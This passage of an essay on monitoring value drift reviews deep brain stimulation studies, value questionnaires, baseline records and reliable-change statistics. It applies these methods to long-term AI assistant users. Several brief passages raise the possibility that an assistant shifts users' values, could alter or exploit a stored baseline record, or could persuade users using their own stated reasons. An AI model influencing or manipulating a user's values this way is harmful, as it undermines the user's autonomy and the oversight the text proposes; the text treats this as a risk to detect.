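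None of these experiments tested memory for values, which may be more stable than an opinion about infection risk and so easier to recall. There are also no grounds for thinking that relatives remember better, which is another reason to be cautious about ratings made in hindsight, like those in Houeto's 2002 study.

### The same answer with a different meaning

A written baseline avoids the problem of faulty memory, but the person may later give the same answer and mean something different by it. Response shift is a change in the standards or meanings a person uses when answering the same question again. Suppose a patient rates how important loyalty to her friends is to her, from 0 to 10, before treatment and a year later. She answers 8 both times. An interviewer then asks what she has in mind.

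| | Before treatment | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Her answer | 8 | 8 |
| What she means by loyalty | Giving up her own plans when a friend needs her | Not speaking badly of a friend |
| What she would do if a friend needed help on the night of a concert | Miss the concert | Go to the concert |
| The score she would give someone who always chose the concert | 4 | 8 |

The two scores are identical, so a monitor that compared only scores would find no drift, even though her present priorities would earn a 4 by the standard she used before treatment. Her score could also change without any change in her priorities. If she met people who had nursed their friends through long illnesses, she might decide that her own loyalty was nothing special and answer 6, though she would be just as willing to miss the concert.

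To allow for a shift in her standard, it is safer to record what she means at the first interview, with an example of what she would give up, than to ask her at the second to score her earlier self by her present standard. Rescoring would require her to remember her earlier self accurately, and the students could not reliably remember even a single number after a couple of months. Relatives' standards can shift too. A husband who has lived with his wife's impatience for a year may no longer think of it as impatience.

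### Welcoming the change

Some people see the change, remember their old selves correctly and still find nothing wrong, because they judge their new life by their new values. Suppose a man cares about family and achievement. Before treatment, he gives family a weight of 0.7 and achievement 0.3, and a typical year brings him 8 points of family life and 2 of achievement. After treatment, the weights are reversed, and a typical year brings him 3 points of family life and 8 of achievement.

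| | A year before treatment | A year after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by his old priorities | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Judged by his new priorities | 3.8 | 6.5 |

The person's life has got worse by his old priorities but greatly improved by his new ones. He has made no error of perception, memory or arithmetic in judging it better. People tend to arrange their lives around what they currently value, so much drift will probably look like progress to the person who has drifted. His approval is therefore weak evidence of whether his values have changed, though it may matter a great deal to whether the change is harmful.

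A raised mood can have a similar effect without changing the person's values. The Melbourne patient who could not stop talking, for example, was sorry to lose the feeling. Patient 6 in the epilepsy trial was glad that her device had become part of her, and AI users may likewise approve of conversations that influenced them. But people do not automatically approve of what they have become. Janet, for instance, had mixed feelings about losing interest in friends.

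Showing people their own earlier answers might help tell these cases apart. Someone who had misremembered should be surprised, while someone who welcomed the change would probably recognise the old answers and explain why they no longer agree. A person with impaired insight might accept the old answers but insist, against other evidence, that they still live by them. This is a proposal, and response shift would complicate it because a person may now interpret an old answer differently.

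### Whether relatives report more change

If patients often miss changes in themselves, their relatives should report more of them. The results of *Subjectively perceived personality and mood changes associated with subthalamic stimulation* (Lewis, Maier and colleagues, 2014) fit this expectation. The study assessed 27 patients with Parkinson's disease before surgery and a year after it. Ten of the 23 caregivers interviewed (44%) perceived a change in the patient's personality, compared with six of the patients (22%).

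The gap is suggestive, but the numbers are small. If patients and caregivers were two unrelated groups, a difference this wide would arise by chance more than one time in ten. The totals also don't show how many couples disagreed. It could be as few as four, if the caregivers of all six patients who perceived a change were among the ten who saw one, or as many as sixteen, if none of them were. A tendency to hypomania before surgery helped predict which patients perceived a change, either because such people change more or because they are more willing to say so.

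Patients and relatives gave more similar accounts in a Scandinavian study. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) asked 32 patients and a close relative of each whether 44 personality characteristics had increased, decreased or stayed the same in the patient since treatment began. Seventeen patients had DBS and fifteen had a pump that delivers levodopa into the intestine. In the DBS group, 12 patients and 13 relatives reported that the patient had become less extraverted, and 11 patients and 14 relatives reported more neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and unstable emotions. Eleven of these patients also described themselves as less conscientious, so at least some patients were aware of unflattering changes in themselves.

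Patients and relatives differed significantly only on agreeableness, which includes helpfulness and trust, and only in the DBS group. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, while seven relatives (four, according to the paper's abstract) thought the patient had become less so. The disagreement deserves attention because agreeableness is probably the closest of the five traits to a person's values, but it was the only significant result in ten comparisons. The team also counted even a small surplus of "increased" over "decreased" answers as an increase, and the DBS patients were typically looking back over four years.

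Patients sometimes report more problems than their relatives do. In *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease*, Staubo, Størset and colleagues (2026) had 42 pairs of patients and caregivers in Norway and Sweden fill in questionnaires separately. The patients were taking dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine and can cause impulse control disorders such as compulsive gambling or buying. On the main questionnaire, patients averaged 8.7 points and caregivers 8.4. Twenty patients scored themselves higher than their caregiver did, 17 lower and five the same. On a second questionnaire, patients reported significantly more problems, averaging 6.5 points to the caregivers' 4.8. The study asked about current behaviour rather than change, and it was not a study of DBS.

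Despite these similar averages, scores within couples could differ greatly. On the main questionnaire, about 95% of patients' scores should fall between 19 points below and 20 points above their caregiver's score, a very wide range when the average score is under 9. Staubo and colleagues conclude that patients' and caregivers' reports cannot replace each other.

Their result conflicts with a 2015 Swiss study, in which Baumann-Vogel and colleagues compared 64 pairs using the second of these questionnaires. Caregivers in that study reported more hypersexuality, overuse of medication and punding (aimlessly repeating an activity) than patients did. The results may differ because the Swiss patients had been ill for longer, 11.8 years on average against 7.6, or because people have since become more aware of these disorders, but neither explanation has much evidence yet.

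Agreement is better when researchers ask how much the patient has improved. In *Triple perspective*, Mellace, Mameli and colleagues (2025) collected 0-to-10 ratings of psychological improvement six months after DBS. Patients averaged 6.4, caregivers 6.1 and neurologists 5.9. Among the 20 patients with all three ratings, the agreement coefficient was 0.74 (1 is perfect agreement), with a plausible range of 0.41 to 0.90. These ratings suggest that patients can judge the benefit of treatment. But two people can agree that a patient is much better and still disagree about what he now cares about. Adrian and his wife, for example, could both have given his recovery from compulsions a high score.

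### What distorts a relative's report

The strain of caring for someone may affect how a caregiver sees them. Mosley, Breakspear and colleagues (2018), in *Caregiver burden and caregiver appraisal of psychiatric symptoms*, followed 64 Australian patients and their caregivers from before DBS surgery. Caregivers felt more burdened when they rated the patient as impulsive or lacking in empathy, though a poor rating of the relationship was by far the strongest predictor of burden. The correlation with impulsivity may arise because impulsive behaviour exhausts caregivers, or because exhausted caregivers judge the same behaviour more harshly.

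Caregivers' opinions also changed little. Those who had rated the patient as impulsive or unempathetic before surgery usually went on doing so, and no other baseline measure predicted their later ratings. Yet a psychiatrist and a neurologist identified some patients who had developed new psychiatric symptoms from the stimulation. By six weeks after surgery, burden had increased significantly more among these patients' caregivers than among the others, but ratings of impulsiveness showed no such difference. These caregivers were under strain from something that their impulsiveness ratings had not captured, so a monitor should ask relatives how they are coping as well as how the patient is behaving.

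Recovery can also upset an arrangement that a relative has grown used to. Cavallieri, Ghirotto and colleagues (2023), in *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, reviewed nine interview studies of 117 caregivers in total. Many felt unprepared for the changes, feared the patient's new behaviour and struggled to explain it, and had to relearn how to be both a caregiver and a partner. In one of the studies, by Schüpbach and colleagues, 17 of 24 couples had marital conflicts. A wife who has made all the decisions for ten years may see her husband's recovered independence as selfishness. He may also have become selfish, and her discomfort alone is not enough to tell which.

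Relatives have private interests too. A son who relies on his father's money has a reason to call it a change of character when his father becomes reluctant to lend. If the father becomes more generous, the son has a reason to keep quiet. He need not be dishonest in either case, since people notice changes that hurt them more readily than changes that benefit them.

Relatives don't see some behaviour. In the study by Staubo and colleagues, five patients scored above the threshold for an impulse control disorder. Caregivers' answers matched for the two with compulsive shopping or binge eating, but not for the three with hypersexuality. The researchers speculate that patients may hide the worst problems out of shame or fear of losing their medication. Conversation with an AI assistant is usually just as private. Motives are even harder to observe, and Mellace and colleagues note that relatives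 and doctors judge visible symptoms better than inner states such as anxiety.

The choice of informant adds a further bias. Patients in the Scandinavian studies picked their own informants. Staubo and colleagues obtained complete caregiver data for only 42 of their 100 participants. Some patients lived alone and had nobody close to invite, and one clinic forgot to hand out the forms. Someone whose changed priorities have driven friends and family away may have no informant left.

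### Using disagreement as a reason to look further

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a monitor should not simply believe either the patient or the relative. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients have drifted. Patients report a change in 40% of the cases where they have drifted and 10% of the cases where they have not. Relatives report a change in 60% and 20% of those cases, respectively. The calculation assumes that the patient's errors are unrelated to the relative's.

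| Who reports a change | People | Of whom really drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 5 |
| Only one of them | 31 | 10 |
| Neither | 62 | 5 |

(The rows add up to 99 because of rounding.) A clinician who always believed the relative would flag 28 people, 16 of them wrongly, and miss 8 of the 20 who had drifted. One who always believed the patient would miss 12. When patient and relative disagree, the chance of drift rises from one in five to about one in three, which justifies another conversation but would be a poor basis for changing treatment. Real couples also talk to each other and share blind spots, so their agreement would be less informative than it is here.

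For the comparison to mean much, the interviewer has to question the two people separately, about the same period and the same kinds of behaviour, before either knows what the other has said. What to do next depends on the pattern:

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Only the relative reports a change | The patient does not see it, misremembers or welcomes it; the relative is under strain or misses an old role | Ask both for recent examples, show the patient their earlier answers, ask how the relative is coping |
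| Only the patient reports a change | The relative cannot see the behaviour; the patient expected to change and so finds change | Ask the patient in private what they now do differently |
| They report opposite changes | They are using different standards or different starting points | Ask each of them what they are comparing the present with |

A couple who both report no change may also be mistaken. Some clinicians who worked with Staubo and colleagues had seen more severe impulse control problems in the patients than the patients or their caregivers reported. Monitoring that relied on someone raising a concern would miss such cases, so it also needs measurements on a fixed schedule.

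## Choosing what to measure and recording a baseline

Scheduled measurements are useful only if someone chooses them in advance and takes the first set before the machine can have any effect. With DBS, that means before surgery, but in 2016 Ineichen and colleagues found few measures that could detect subtle changes in a patient's values or moral sensitivity.

Moral sensitivity here means the ability to notice that a situation raises a moral issue, which is different from having moral convictions. Suppose a man still believes as firmly as ever that it is wrong to humiliate people, but after treatment no longer notices when his jokes do so. His answers to a questionnaire about his values would not change, but his wife would find him crueller. Ineichen and colleagues suggest only that such an effect is possible. The closest evidence they cite is a study that found lower moral reasoning scores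 in 15 patients, a sample too small to be conclusive.

Ten years later the situation is only somewhat better. Ineichen, Christen and Tanner (2017), in *Measuring value sensitivity in medicine*, proposed a test of the ability to recognise value-related issues, but designed it for medical practitioners, not patients. Hurley (2024), in *Staying "True to You" with Deep Brain Stimulation*, drew up worksheets on which patients and caregivers record the patient's core values before surgery, but these are preliminary and untested. Most writing on the subject still contains no measurements. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a review of ten years of publications, covered 77 works, of which 65 were commentaries, literature reviews and similar texts, ten were interview studies and two reported original quantitative data.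 The biggest advance is probably a study at the Cleveland Clinic that followed characteristics the patients themselves chose.

Anyone planning a baseline today can choose from four kinds of measure:

| Measure | What it can detect | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value questionnaire | Shifts in the importance of broad aims such as security or achievement | Whether the person acts on those aims | A few minutes |
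| Trait and impulsivity scales | Changed habits of feeling and acting, compulsive behaviour | New aims in someone whose temperament is the same | A few minutes per scale |
| Behavioural task | Changed choices that the person may not notice or admit | The reason for the change | Supervision, and often real money |
| Characteristics the person names | Loss of qualities that matter to this person | Anything nobody thought to name beforehand | An interview, and results that are hard to compare between people |

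### Schwartz's circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the theory behind the most widely used value questionnaires. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021), he derives values from three things that all humans have to manage: their biological needs, their dealings with other people, and the survival and welfare of their groups. People in different cultures should therefore recognise the same basic values and differ mainly in how they rank them.

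The theory arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Going round from power, the order is achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for people close to you), tradition, conformity and security, which brings the circle back to power. The values form four larger groups, with hedonism on the border between two of them:

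| Group | Main values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | Self-enhancement |

The circle could help a monitor judge whether an apparent change is plausible. If achievement becomes more important to someone, power should tend to rise with it, and benevolence and universalism should tend to fall. If one value jumps and its neighbours don't change, that looks more like a misread question. However, the theory mostly describes how values relate across many people, so it is less certain that one person's values change in this pattern.

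Schwartz's most recent questionnaire, the PVQ-RR (revised Portrait Values Questionnaire), divides the same circle into 19 narrower values. Its 57 short portraits, three for each value, include "It is important to her to have a good time". Respondents rate how similar they are to the person in each portrait, on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Nine out of ten people finish in four to eight minutes. Respondents don't have to describe their values in the abstract, which helps with patients who have never put theirs into words.

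The finer division would have helped in assessing Janet, the Amsterdam patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who stopped putting friendship first. The PVQ-RR scores devotion to the welfare of people close to you separately from avoiding upsetting anyone. If treatment had only freed her from a fear of displeasing people, her score for avoiding upsetting others should have fallen while her score for devotion stayed about the same. A fall in the devotion score would have been better evidence of drift.

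Narrower values are also harder to measure. A common index of reliability, which runs up to 1, measures how well answers to questions about the same value agree. Schwartz reports an average of 0.72 for the 19 values, with a range from 0.48 to 0.84, compared with 0.77 when the same questionnaire is scored for the ten broader values. These figures are adequate for comparing large groups but leave a lot of uncertainty about one person.

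The wording also has to stay the same. *Basic human values during the COVID-19 outbreak* had participants answer a 21-item version of the questionnaire twice, once about their usual life and once about life during the pandemic. The average conservation score was 50.6 out of 100 for usual life and 61.0 for the pandemic. If a baseline asks about life in general and a later questionnaire asks about life with the implant, the scores could differ by that much without any lasting change in the person.

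### Why scores are centred, and what centring hides

Some people give high ratings to everything. Researchers therefore usually centre the scores, which means subtracting each person's average rating from each of their ratings. Take an invented patient who rates only four values, before treatment and a year later:

| | Benevolence | Security | Achievement | Stimulation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
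| Before, as rated | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Before, centred | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| A year later, as rated | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| A year later, centred | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

All her ratings rose by a point, perhaps because she was in a better mood or had become more willing to agree with whatever a form suggested. Her centred scores didn't change, which shows that her priorities stayed the same. Schwartz argues that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, and that researchers should therefore centre the scores to measure each value's relative importance.

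Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, object that a person's average rating may itself carry information. Someone who rates every value low may not be guided much by values. This matters a great deal in Parkinson's disease. The man in Houeto's 2002 study who no longer cared about seeing his friends might have rated everything lower. If all his ratings had dropped equally, his centred scores would have shown no change.

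Centred scores also depend on one another. Suppose the patient in the table had changed only her rating of achievement, from 3 to 5. Her average would rise to 4.0 and her centred score for benevolence would fall from +1.5 to +1.0, although she rated it 5 both times. The lower score correctly reflects benevolence's importance relative to her other values, but a family member who heard that her "benevolence score" had fallen could easily think she had rated it lower. It is safest to store the original ratings, use centred scores to look for changed priorities, and watch the average separately for signs of apathy or elation.

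### Trait and impulsivity scales

Clinics already use many scales for personality and impulsiveness. *Daily Habits in Parkinson's Disease* validated a new questionnaire on everyday habits and compared it with two standard scales. The Questionnaire for Impulsive-Compulsive Disorders in Parkinson's Disease screens for problems such as compulsive gambling or buying, and the Barratt Impulsiveness Scale measures a general tendency to act hastily. Other scales cover broad traits such as extraversion, or the apathy and disinhibition that can follow frontal lobe damage.

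None of these is a good measure of values. Borg and Bardi cite a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which people who gave high priority to power tended to be less agreeable. The correlation was −0.57 with centred scores, which is strong for personality research but leaves about two-thirds of the variation in one unexplained by the other. With uncentred ratings it was only −0.25. Some newer trait models add a sixth trait, honesty-humility, which has more moral content than the usual five but is still a tendency rather than an aim.

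A baseline should include trait and mood scales because changes in traits or mood can be mistaken for value drift. If a patient starts buying expensive gifts, a rise in impulsiveness with steady value scores suggests haste, while a rise in benevolence with steady impulsiveness suggests that the patient's priorities have changed. But a clinic that used only trait scales could easily miss a change in values. In *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function*, for example, patients with DBS differed significantly from patients on medication in only one trait, extraversion, but that difference has no bearing on whether the two groups cared about different things.

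### A choice between money now and money later

Questionnaires rely on what people are able and willing to report about themselves. In a behavioural task, researchers infer a tendency from choices instead. One common task measures delay discounting, the extent to which a reward is worth less to someone because they have to wait for it. Psychologists often describe it with the formula

V = A / (1 + kD)

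where A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay, V is what the delayed reward is worth to the person now, and k is the person's discount rate. A higher k means less patience.

Suppose a patient can have €60 today or €100 in 30 days. If her k is 0.01 per day, the later reward is worth 100 / (1 + 0.01 × 30) = €76.92 to her now, so we would expect her to wait. If her k is 0.05, it is worth 100 / (1 + 0.05 × 30) = €40, and we would expect her to take the €60. To estimate k, a researcher varies the immediate amount until the patient finds the two options equally attractive. If that happens at €60, 60 = 100 / (1 + 30k), which gives a k of about 0.022.

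If her k rose from 0.01 to 0.05 after treatment, she would have become much less willing to wait, whether or not she had noticed, but the task would not show why. She might have become more impulsive, or have an urgent bill, or doubt that the clinic will pay. She might also have come to care more about a friend who needs the money this week, in which case her values would have changed, though not towards impatience.

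Some behavioural tasks suggest that brain stimulation makes people hasty, but Ineichen and colleagues cite one study in which patients with DBS avoided ambiguous risks more. The tasks probably measure different abilities. A task closer to values would make the person choose between two conflicting aims. For instance, they could divide a real payment between themselves and a charity, but the sum would have to be large enough for the choice to matter.

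### Asking people what matters to them

A standard scale covers only what its designers thought to include. The alternative is to ask each patient what matters to them and track that. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* (Kubu, Ford and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of this approach from the Cleveland Clinic. Before surgery, patients with Parkinson's disease ranked their goals for their symptoms, such as less tremor, and for their lives, such as continuing to work or going to a grandson's football games. Most had changed their rankings within three months of surgery.

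When symptoms improved, patients tended to re-rank their symptom goals, presumably because a problem that is under control is less urgent. The rankings of life goals changed less, and the changes were unrelated to whether DBS had helped the patient achieve those goals. This suggests that achieving a goal did not cause the re-ranking, but something else about the treatment could have, so Kubu and colleagues go too far in concluding that DBS "did not change what participants value most". Goals also reflect values only loosely. A grandfather who can now drive to every match may stop listing that as a goal while loving his grandson just as much, so a baseline should record both the goal and the value behind it.

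In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, the same group (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) then asked about character, starting from the patients' own fears. The team approached 58 consecutive patients whom the clinic had approved for DBS between February 2018 and December 2019. Four had no partner, relative or friend who could take part, and two others did not join. Of the 52 patients recruited, 49 completed all three assessments with their care partner. Most of the partners were spouses, and on average the partners had known the patient for 34 years.

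Before surgery, each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. The largest group of answers concerned positive emotion, including humour, optimism and friendliness, followed by thinking ability and virtues such as integrity and loyalty to family. Patient and partner then separately rated, from 0 to 10, how strongly the patient showed each characteristic the patient had named, using the patient's own description of it. They repeated the ratings 6 and 12 months after surgery.

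Patients' and partners' average ratings both rose over time, towards the levels that patients remembered from before the illness. When a patient's ratings rose, the partner's tended to rise too, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.66. The increases were not significantly related to how much the patient's movement had improved.

Merner and colleagues also looked at individuals, counting any change of at least one standard deviation between the baseline and six months:

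| | Patients' ratings | Partners' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Increases | 38, in 23 patients | 37, in 21 patients |
| Decreases | 5, in 4 patients | 5, in 4 patients |

Patients and partners disagreed on some changes, even though their totals matched. One partner but no patient reported a large loss of a prosocial characteristic, a category that covers kindness, love and generosity. One patient but no partner reported a loss of virtue. Two losses in each column concerned thinking ability. The researchers acknowledge that the one-standard-deviation cut-off is a statistical convenience. It does not establish that a change was real or that it mattered.

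This is better evidence than most of the earlier work. The team recruited patients consecutively instead of picking interesting cases, nobody had to recall the baseline from memory, and the characteristics measured mattered to the patients. The findings weaken the claim that DBS commonly takes away what patients value about themselves.

But the study had no control group, so it cannot show that DBS caused the increases. Similar patients who did not have the operation might also have given higher ratings a year later, for example if they were unusually anxious at the first assessment. Merner and colleagues think it unlikely that patients were simply persuading themselves that a hard decision had been right, because the follow-ups came 6 and 12 months after surgery. This reasoning is not very convincing, since someone who has had brain surgery may want to justify it for years. The sample was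 also small, came from one hospital and was over 90% white, and it excluded anyone without a care partner.

A more basic limitation for detecting value drift is that patients rated how much they showed a characteristic, not how much it mattered to them. Someone could remain just as kind out of habit while caring less about kindness. The three characteristics were also fixed before surgery, so a new taste for gambling would go undetected unless it weakened one of them. A simple remedy for both problems would be for the interviewer to ask for a new list of three at each follow-up before showing the patient the old one. A changed list would not prove drift, but it would be a good reason to ask what had happened.

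### Which past to compare with

The illness and its treatment may already have changed a person by the period just before surgery, which is the obvious baseline. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Personality of Patients with Parkinson's Disease Affect the Decision*, compared 38 patients scheduled for DBS with 40 treated with medication and 51 healthy people. The two patient groups did not differ significantly in personality, but people with Parkinson's disease were more neurotic, introverted, submissive and dependent on others than the healthy group. The comparison cannot show whether the disease caused these differences, but a patient who became more assertive after surgery could be returning towards their earlier personality.

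Medication also complicates the baseline, since Wilt and colleagues link Parkinson's drugs to impulsivity and lower doses to apathy. If someone takes a high dose at baseline and a low dose a year later, researchers might blame the stimulator for a loss of interest in excitement that the lower dose caused. Waiting for an operation may also affect people. Scharfenort and colleagues mention a study in which patients awaiting DBS differed in personality from other people of their age. The researchers suggested that stress about the coming surgery might be one reason. It would be sensible to take the first readings months before the operation, and to record the drugs, doses and mood each time.

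The other candidate is the person before the illness, the self many patients hope to recover. Usually nobody measured that self, so the main source is memory, which is biased towards the present. It may also be the wrong standard. Thomson and colleagues warn that people who have lived through years or decades of depression should not expect those years to leave no mark. Even without an illness, a man of 60 would not normally want the priorities he had at 35.

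The readings from before surgery should serve as the baseline for detecting change, because only they were written down at the time. An account of the person before the illness, clearly labelled as a memory, can help interpret the direction of that change. Suppose a woman rates the importance of her independence at 4 out of 10 before surgery and 7 a year later, and had said at the first interview that it would have been 8 before she fell ill. Her rating has risen 3 points from the recorded baseline, apparently back towards where it was before her illness. Old letters, or a friend who knew her then, could make that interpretation more or less credible.

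On Hurley's worksheet, patients list aspects of their personality "lost to or overshadowed" by their condition and, separately, those they consider fundamental. Caregivers complete a matching sheet, and the two then discuss their answers. Both sheets would be useful for a baseline, but it would be wise to store them before that discussion, since the answers would no longer be independent afterwards.

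### When someone has used AI for years

A person who has talked to an AI assistant every day since 2023 can no longer be measured before exposure, as a patient can be in the week before surgery. Their values may have already changed, and a baseline recorded today would include that change. If their values drifted substantially in the first two years of use and then stabilized, later measurements compared with a third-year baseline would show no drift.

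The following suggestions are common sense and have not been validated. The first is to record a baseline now and label it as that of a long-time user. It can reveal later changes but is no evidence about earlier ones. The second is to collect older evidence of what the person cared about, such as diaries, letters, calendars and donation records. This evidence needs cautious interpretation, because people write for an audience and calendars also depend on duty and money. Early conversations with the assistant may also help because they are dated, although the person was already using it by then.

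A major change in use can also serve as a new starting point. Someone about to turn on an assistant's memory, move to a new model or start asking an assistant for advice about their marriage can take several readings beforehand. Those readings would provide a clean comparison for the next stage of coupling, though they would not show what the person valued before ever using AI.

### An illustration: one person's baseline record

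This example and all its numbers are invented. Nora, a 52-year-old teacher, plans to start using an AI assistant with memory for lesson planning and personal advice. She completes the measures three times, two weeks apart, before she opens an account. Her sister Ruth, who sees her most weekends, agrees to be the informant and rates Nora separately.

| Measure | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
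|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 57 PVQ-RR ratings | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Caring for people close to her, centred | +1.5 | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| Freedom to develop her own ideas, centred | +0.8 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Achievement, centred | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Barratt Impulsiveness Scale | 58 | 61 | 57 |
| Sum today that she finds equal to €100 in 30 days | €70 | €75 | €70 |
| Discount rate k, per day | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
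| "I keep promises to friends", Nora's rating out of 10 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| "I keep promises to friends", Ruth's rating of Nora | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Nora's centred score for achievement moved by half a point between the second and third readings, although nothing of note had happened. If her baseline had been a single reading, a half-point change a year later might have looked like drift. A short note beside each date covers her mood, sleep, health and workload. The second reading fell in the week of school inspections, which may explain why her achievement score was higher.

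The record also contains a page in Nora's own words on why she holds her main values. She writes that she puts friends ahead of her career because three of them took turns looking after her when she was ill in 2009. She would turn down a promotion if it meant moving away from them, but would not lend them money she had saved for her daughter. These examples show what she means by loyalty, to guard against response shift. If she changes her mind, she can use the page to check whether she has found a better reason or has stopped thinking about the old one.

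Nora fills everything in on paper or in a program that the assistant cannot access. Ruth keeps one signed and dated copy in a sealed envelope, and another goes into an archive that keeps every version, under an account unconnected to the assistant. At a minimum, the assistant must not be able to alter the record, and preferably it cannot read it either. If it had her page of reasons in its memory, it might repeat them back to her, and her later answers could then match the baseline only because she had been reminded of it. The page would also be very useful to anyone who wanted to persuade her of something. Nora should leave the envelope closed until she has finished the next set of readings, so that her answers reflect what she values then and not what she remembers writing.

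## Telling a real change from measurement noise

Before anyone can say that Nora's values have drifted, they need to know how much her scores vary when her values haven't changed. Psychologists have a standard calculation for comparing two readings, and engineers have one for tracking a long series. Both show that a monitor can easily miss a modest shift in one person and needs many more readings than a clinic or an AI user would normally collect.

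### How large a difference has to be

The reliability of a measure, r, is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people and not from measurement error. It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers often estimate it by testing the same people twice. Error here means anything that alters the answer without altering the thing measured, such as a bad night's sleep or a misread question. The typical size of the error in one score is the standard error of measurement:

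standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − r)

SD is the standard deviation, which describes how widely people's scores spread around their average. The difference between two readings contains two errors, so its standard error is larger:

standard error of the difference = SD × √(2(1 − r))

Dividing a person's change by this second figure gives the reliable change index. If nothing has changed and the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the index will fall outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time. That is the usual threshold, but *Significant individual change should be used as a lower bound* notes that researchers who need less certainty can use 1.65, which raises the rate of false results to 10%, or even about 1, which raises it to 32%.

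In the study by Merner and colleagues, Parkinson's patients rated the three characteristics they most feared losing. The average of a patient's three ratings had a test-retest reliability of 0.828 between 6 and 12 months after surgery. The standard error of the difference is therefore SD × √(2 × 0.172), or 0.587 SD, and the 95% threshold for ruling out noise is 1.96 times that, about 1.15 SD. If the SD were 2 points on the ten-point scale (an invented figure), a patient's average would have to move by 2.3 points to reach that threshold.

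The researchers counted any change of at least 1 SD, which is slightly too lenient by this standard. A change of 1 SD gives an index of 1.71, and noise alone would produce a fall that large about 4.4% of the time. The study included 147 comparisons, three for each of 49 patients. If nobody had changed, we would expect 6 or 7 apparent losses and as many apparent gains. The patients' ratings showed 5 losses and 38 gains.

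So noise cannot explain most of the gains, but it could explain all of the losses. The four patients whose ratings fell may have lost something they valued, but the falls were too small to be good evidence of that.

This recalculation assumes, among other things, that a single rating is as reliable as the average of three. The 0.828 figure is the reliability of the average, but the researchers counted changes in single ratings, which are noisier. If the errors in the three ratings are independent, the reliability of one rating could be as low as about 0.62, and noise alone would then produce about 19 apparent losses, not 6 or 7.

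Assuming that nobody changed is also slightly artificial, since so many ratings clearly rose. Suppose instead that every patient's true rating rose by the same amount, just enough to produce 38 gains. Whether the five observed losses look real then depends mostly on how noisy a single rating is. With a reliability of 0.828, noise would produce less than one apparent loss, so five would suggest that a few patients had really declined. With a reliability of 0.62, noise would produce seven or eight, so five would be unremarkable.

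Other assumptions are less worrying but still uncertain. *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index* states that the index must be normally distributed when nothing has changed. Ratings near the top of a scale often violate this requirement, because a patient who starts at 9.5 has almost no room to rise. A retest after six months also counts real changes over that period as error, which makes the measure look noisier than it is. The calculation also treats SD as the spread of patients' scores. If the researchers used the spread of the changes instead, a 1 SD cut-off would be much easier to cross, and noise would account for about 23 losses.

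### Why a small shift escapes in one person

A realistic shift may be well below 1.15 SD. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) found that a short chatbot conversation temporarily moved people's average value priorities by 0.37 to 0.51 SD, so 0.4 SD is a reasonable size to test.

Suppose a person's priorities shift by 0.4 SD, and a monitor has one reading from before the shift and one from after. With a reliability of 0.828, the true shift is only 0.68 standard errors. The measured difference will cross the threshold only if noise makes it much larger, so the monitor would detect a shift of this size only about 10% of the time.

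Averaging n readings before and n after divides the standard error of the difference by √n. With about 17 readings in each period, the chance of detecting the shift is 80%. The table gives the same calculation for other reliabilities, including those Schwartz reports for the 19 narrow values in the PVQ-RR questionnaire.

| Reliability | Smallest reliable change | Chance of catching a 0.4 SD shift with one reading on each side | Readings needed on each side for an 80% chance |
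|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 (least reliable of the 19 values) | 2.00 SD | 7% | about 51 |
| 0.72 (average of the 19 values) | 1.47 SD | 8% | about 27 |
| 0.828 (Merner's three-item average) | 1.15 SD | 10% | about 17 |
| 0.95 (an unusually good measure) | 0.62 SD | 24% | about 5 |

The first two rows are probably too optimistic because Schwartz's figures come from a single sitting and so leave out week-to-week variation.

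The last column also assumes that the errors in different readings are independent, which is doubtful if the readings are close together. Someone who is exhausted on Monday is probably still tired on Thursday. If half of the error variance came from something that lasts throughout one set of readings, such as a hard winter at work, averaging could not remove that half. Even with a reliability of 0.828 and a thousand readings on each side, the chance of detecting a 0.4 SD shift would then never exceed about 16%. Spreading 17 readings over four months is therefore better than taking them in 17 days.

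The same shift is much easier to detect in a group. If 50 people all shift by 0.4 SD and each gives one reading before and one after, their individual errors mostly cancel, and the average change is nearly five times its standard error. The result would be less clear-cut with real people, who would not all shift equally, but Rahman and colleagues detected their effect with groups of 50. In the hypothetical group, testing each person separately would flag about five people, compared with two or three if nobody had changed. A company could therefore have strong evidence that its product was shifting its users' priorities without being able to identify which users had changed.

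### False alarms from repeated testing

Taking more readings raises the chance of a false alarm if someone tests each one as it arrives. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, twelve independent tests in a year have a 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, chance of producing at least one. Testing ten values every month would make a false alarm almost certain.

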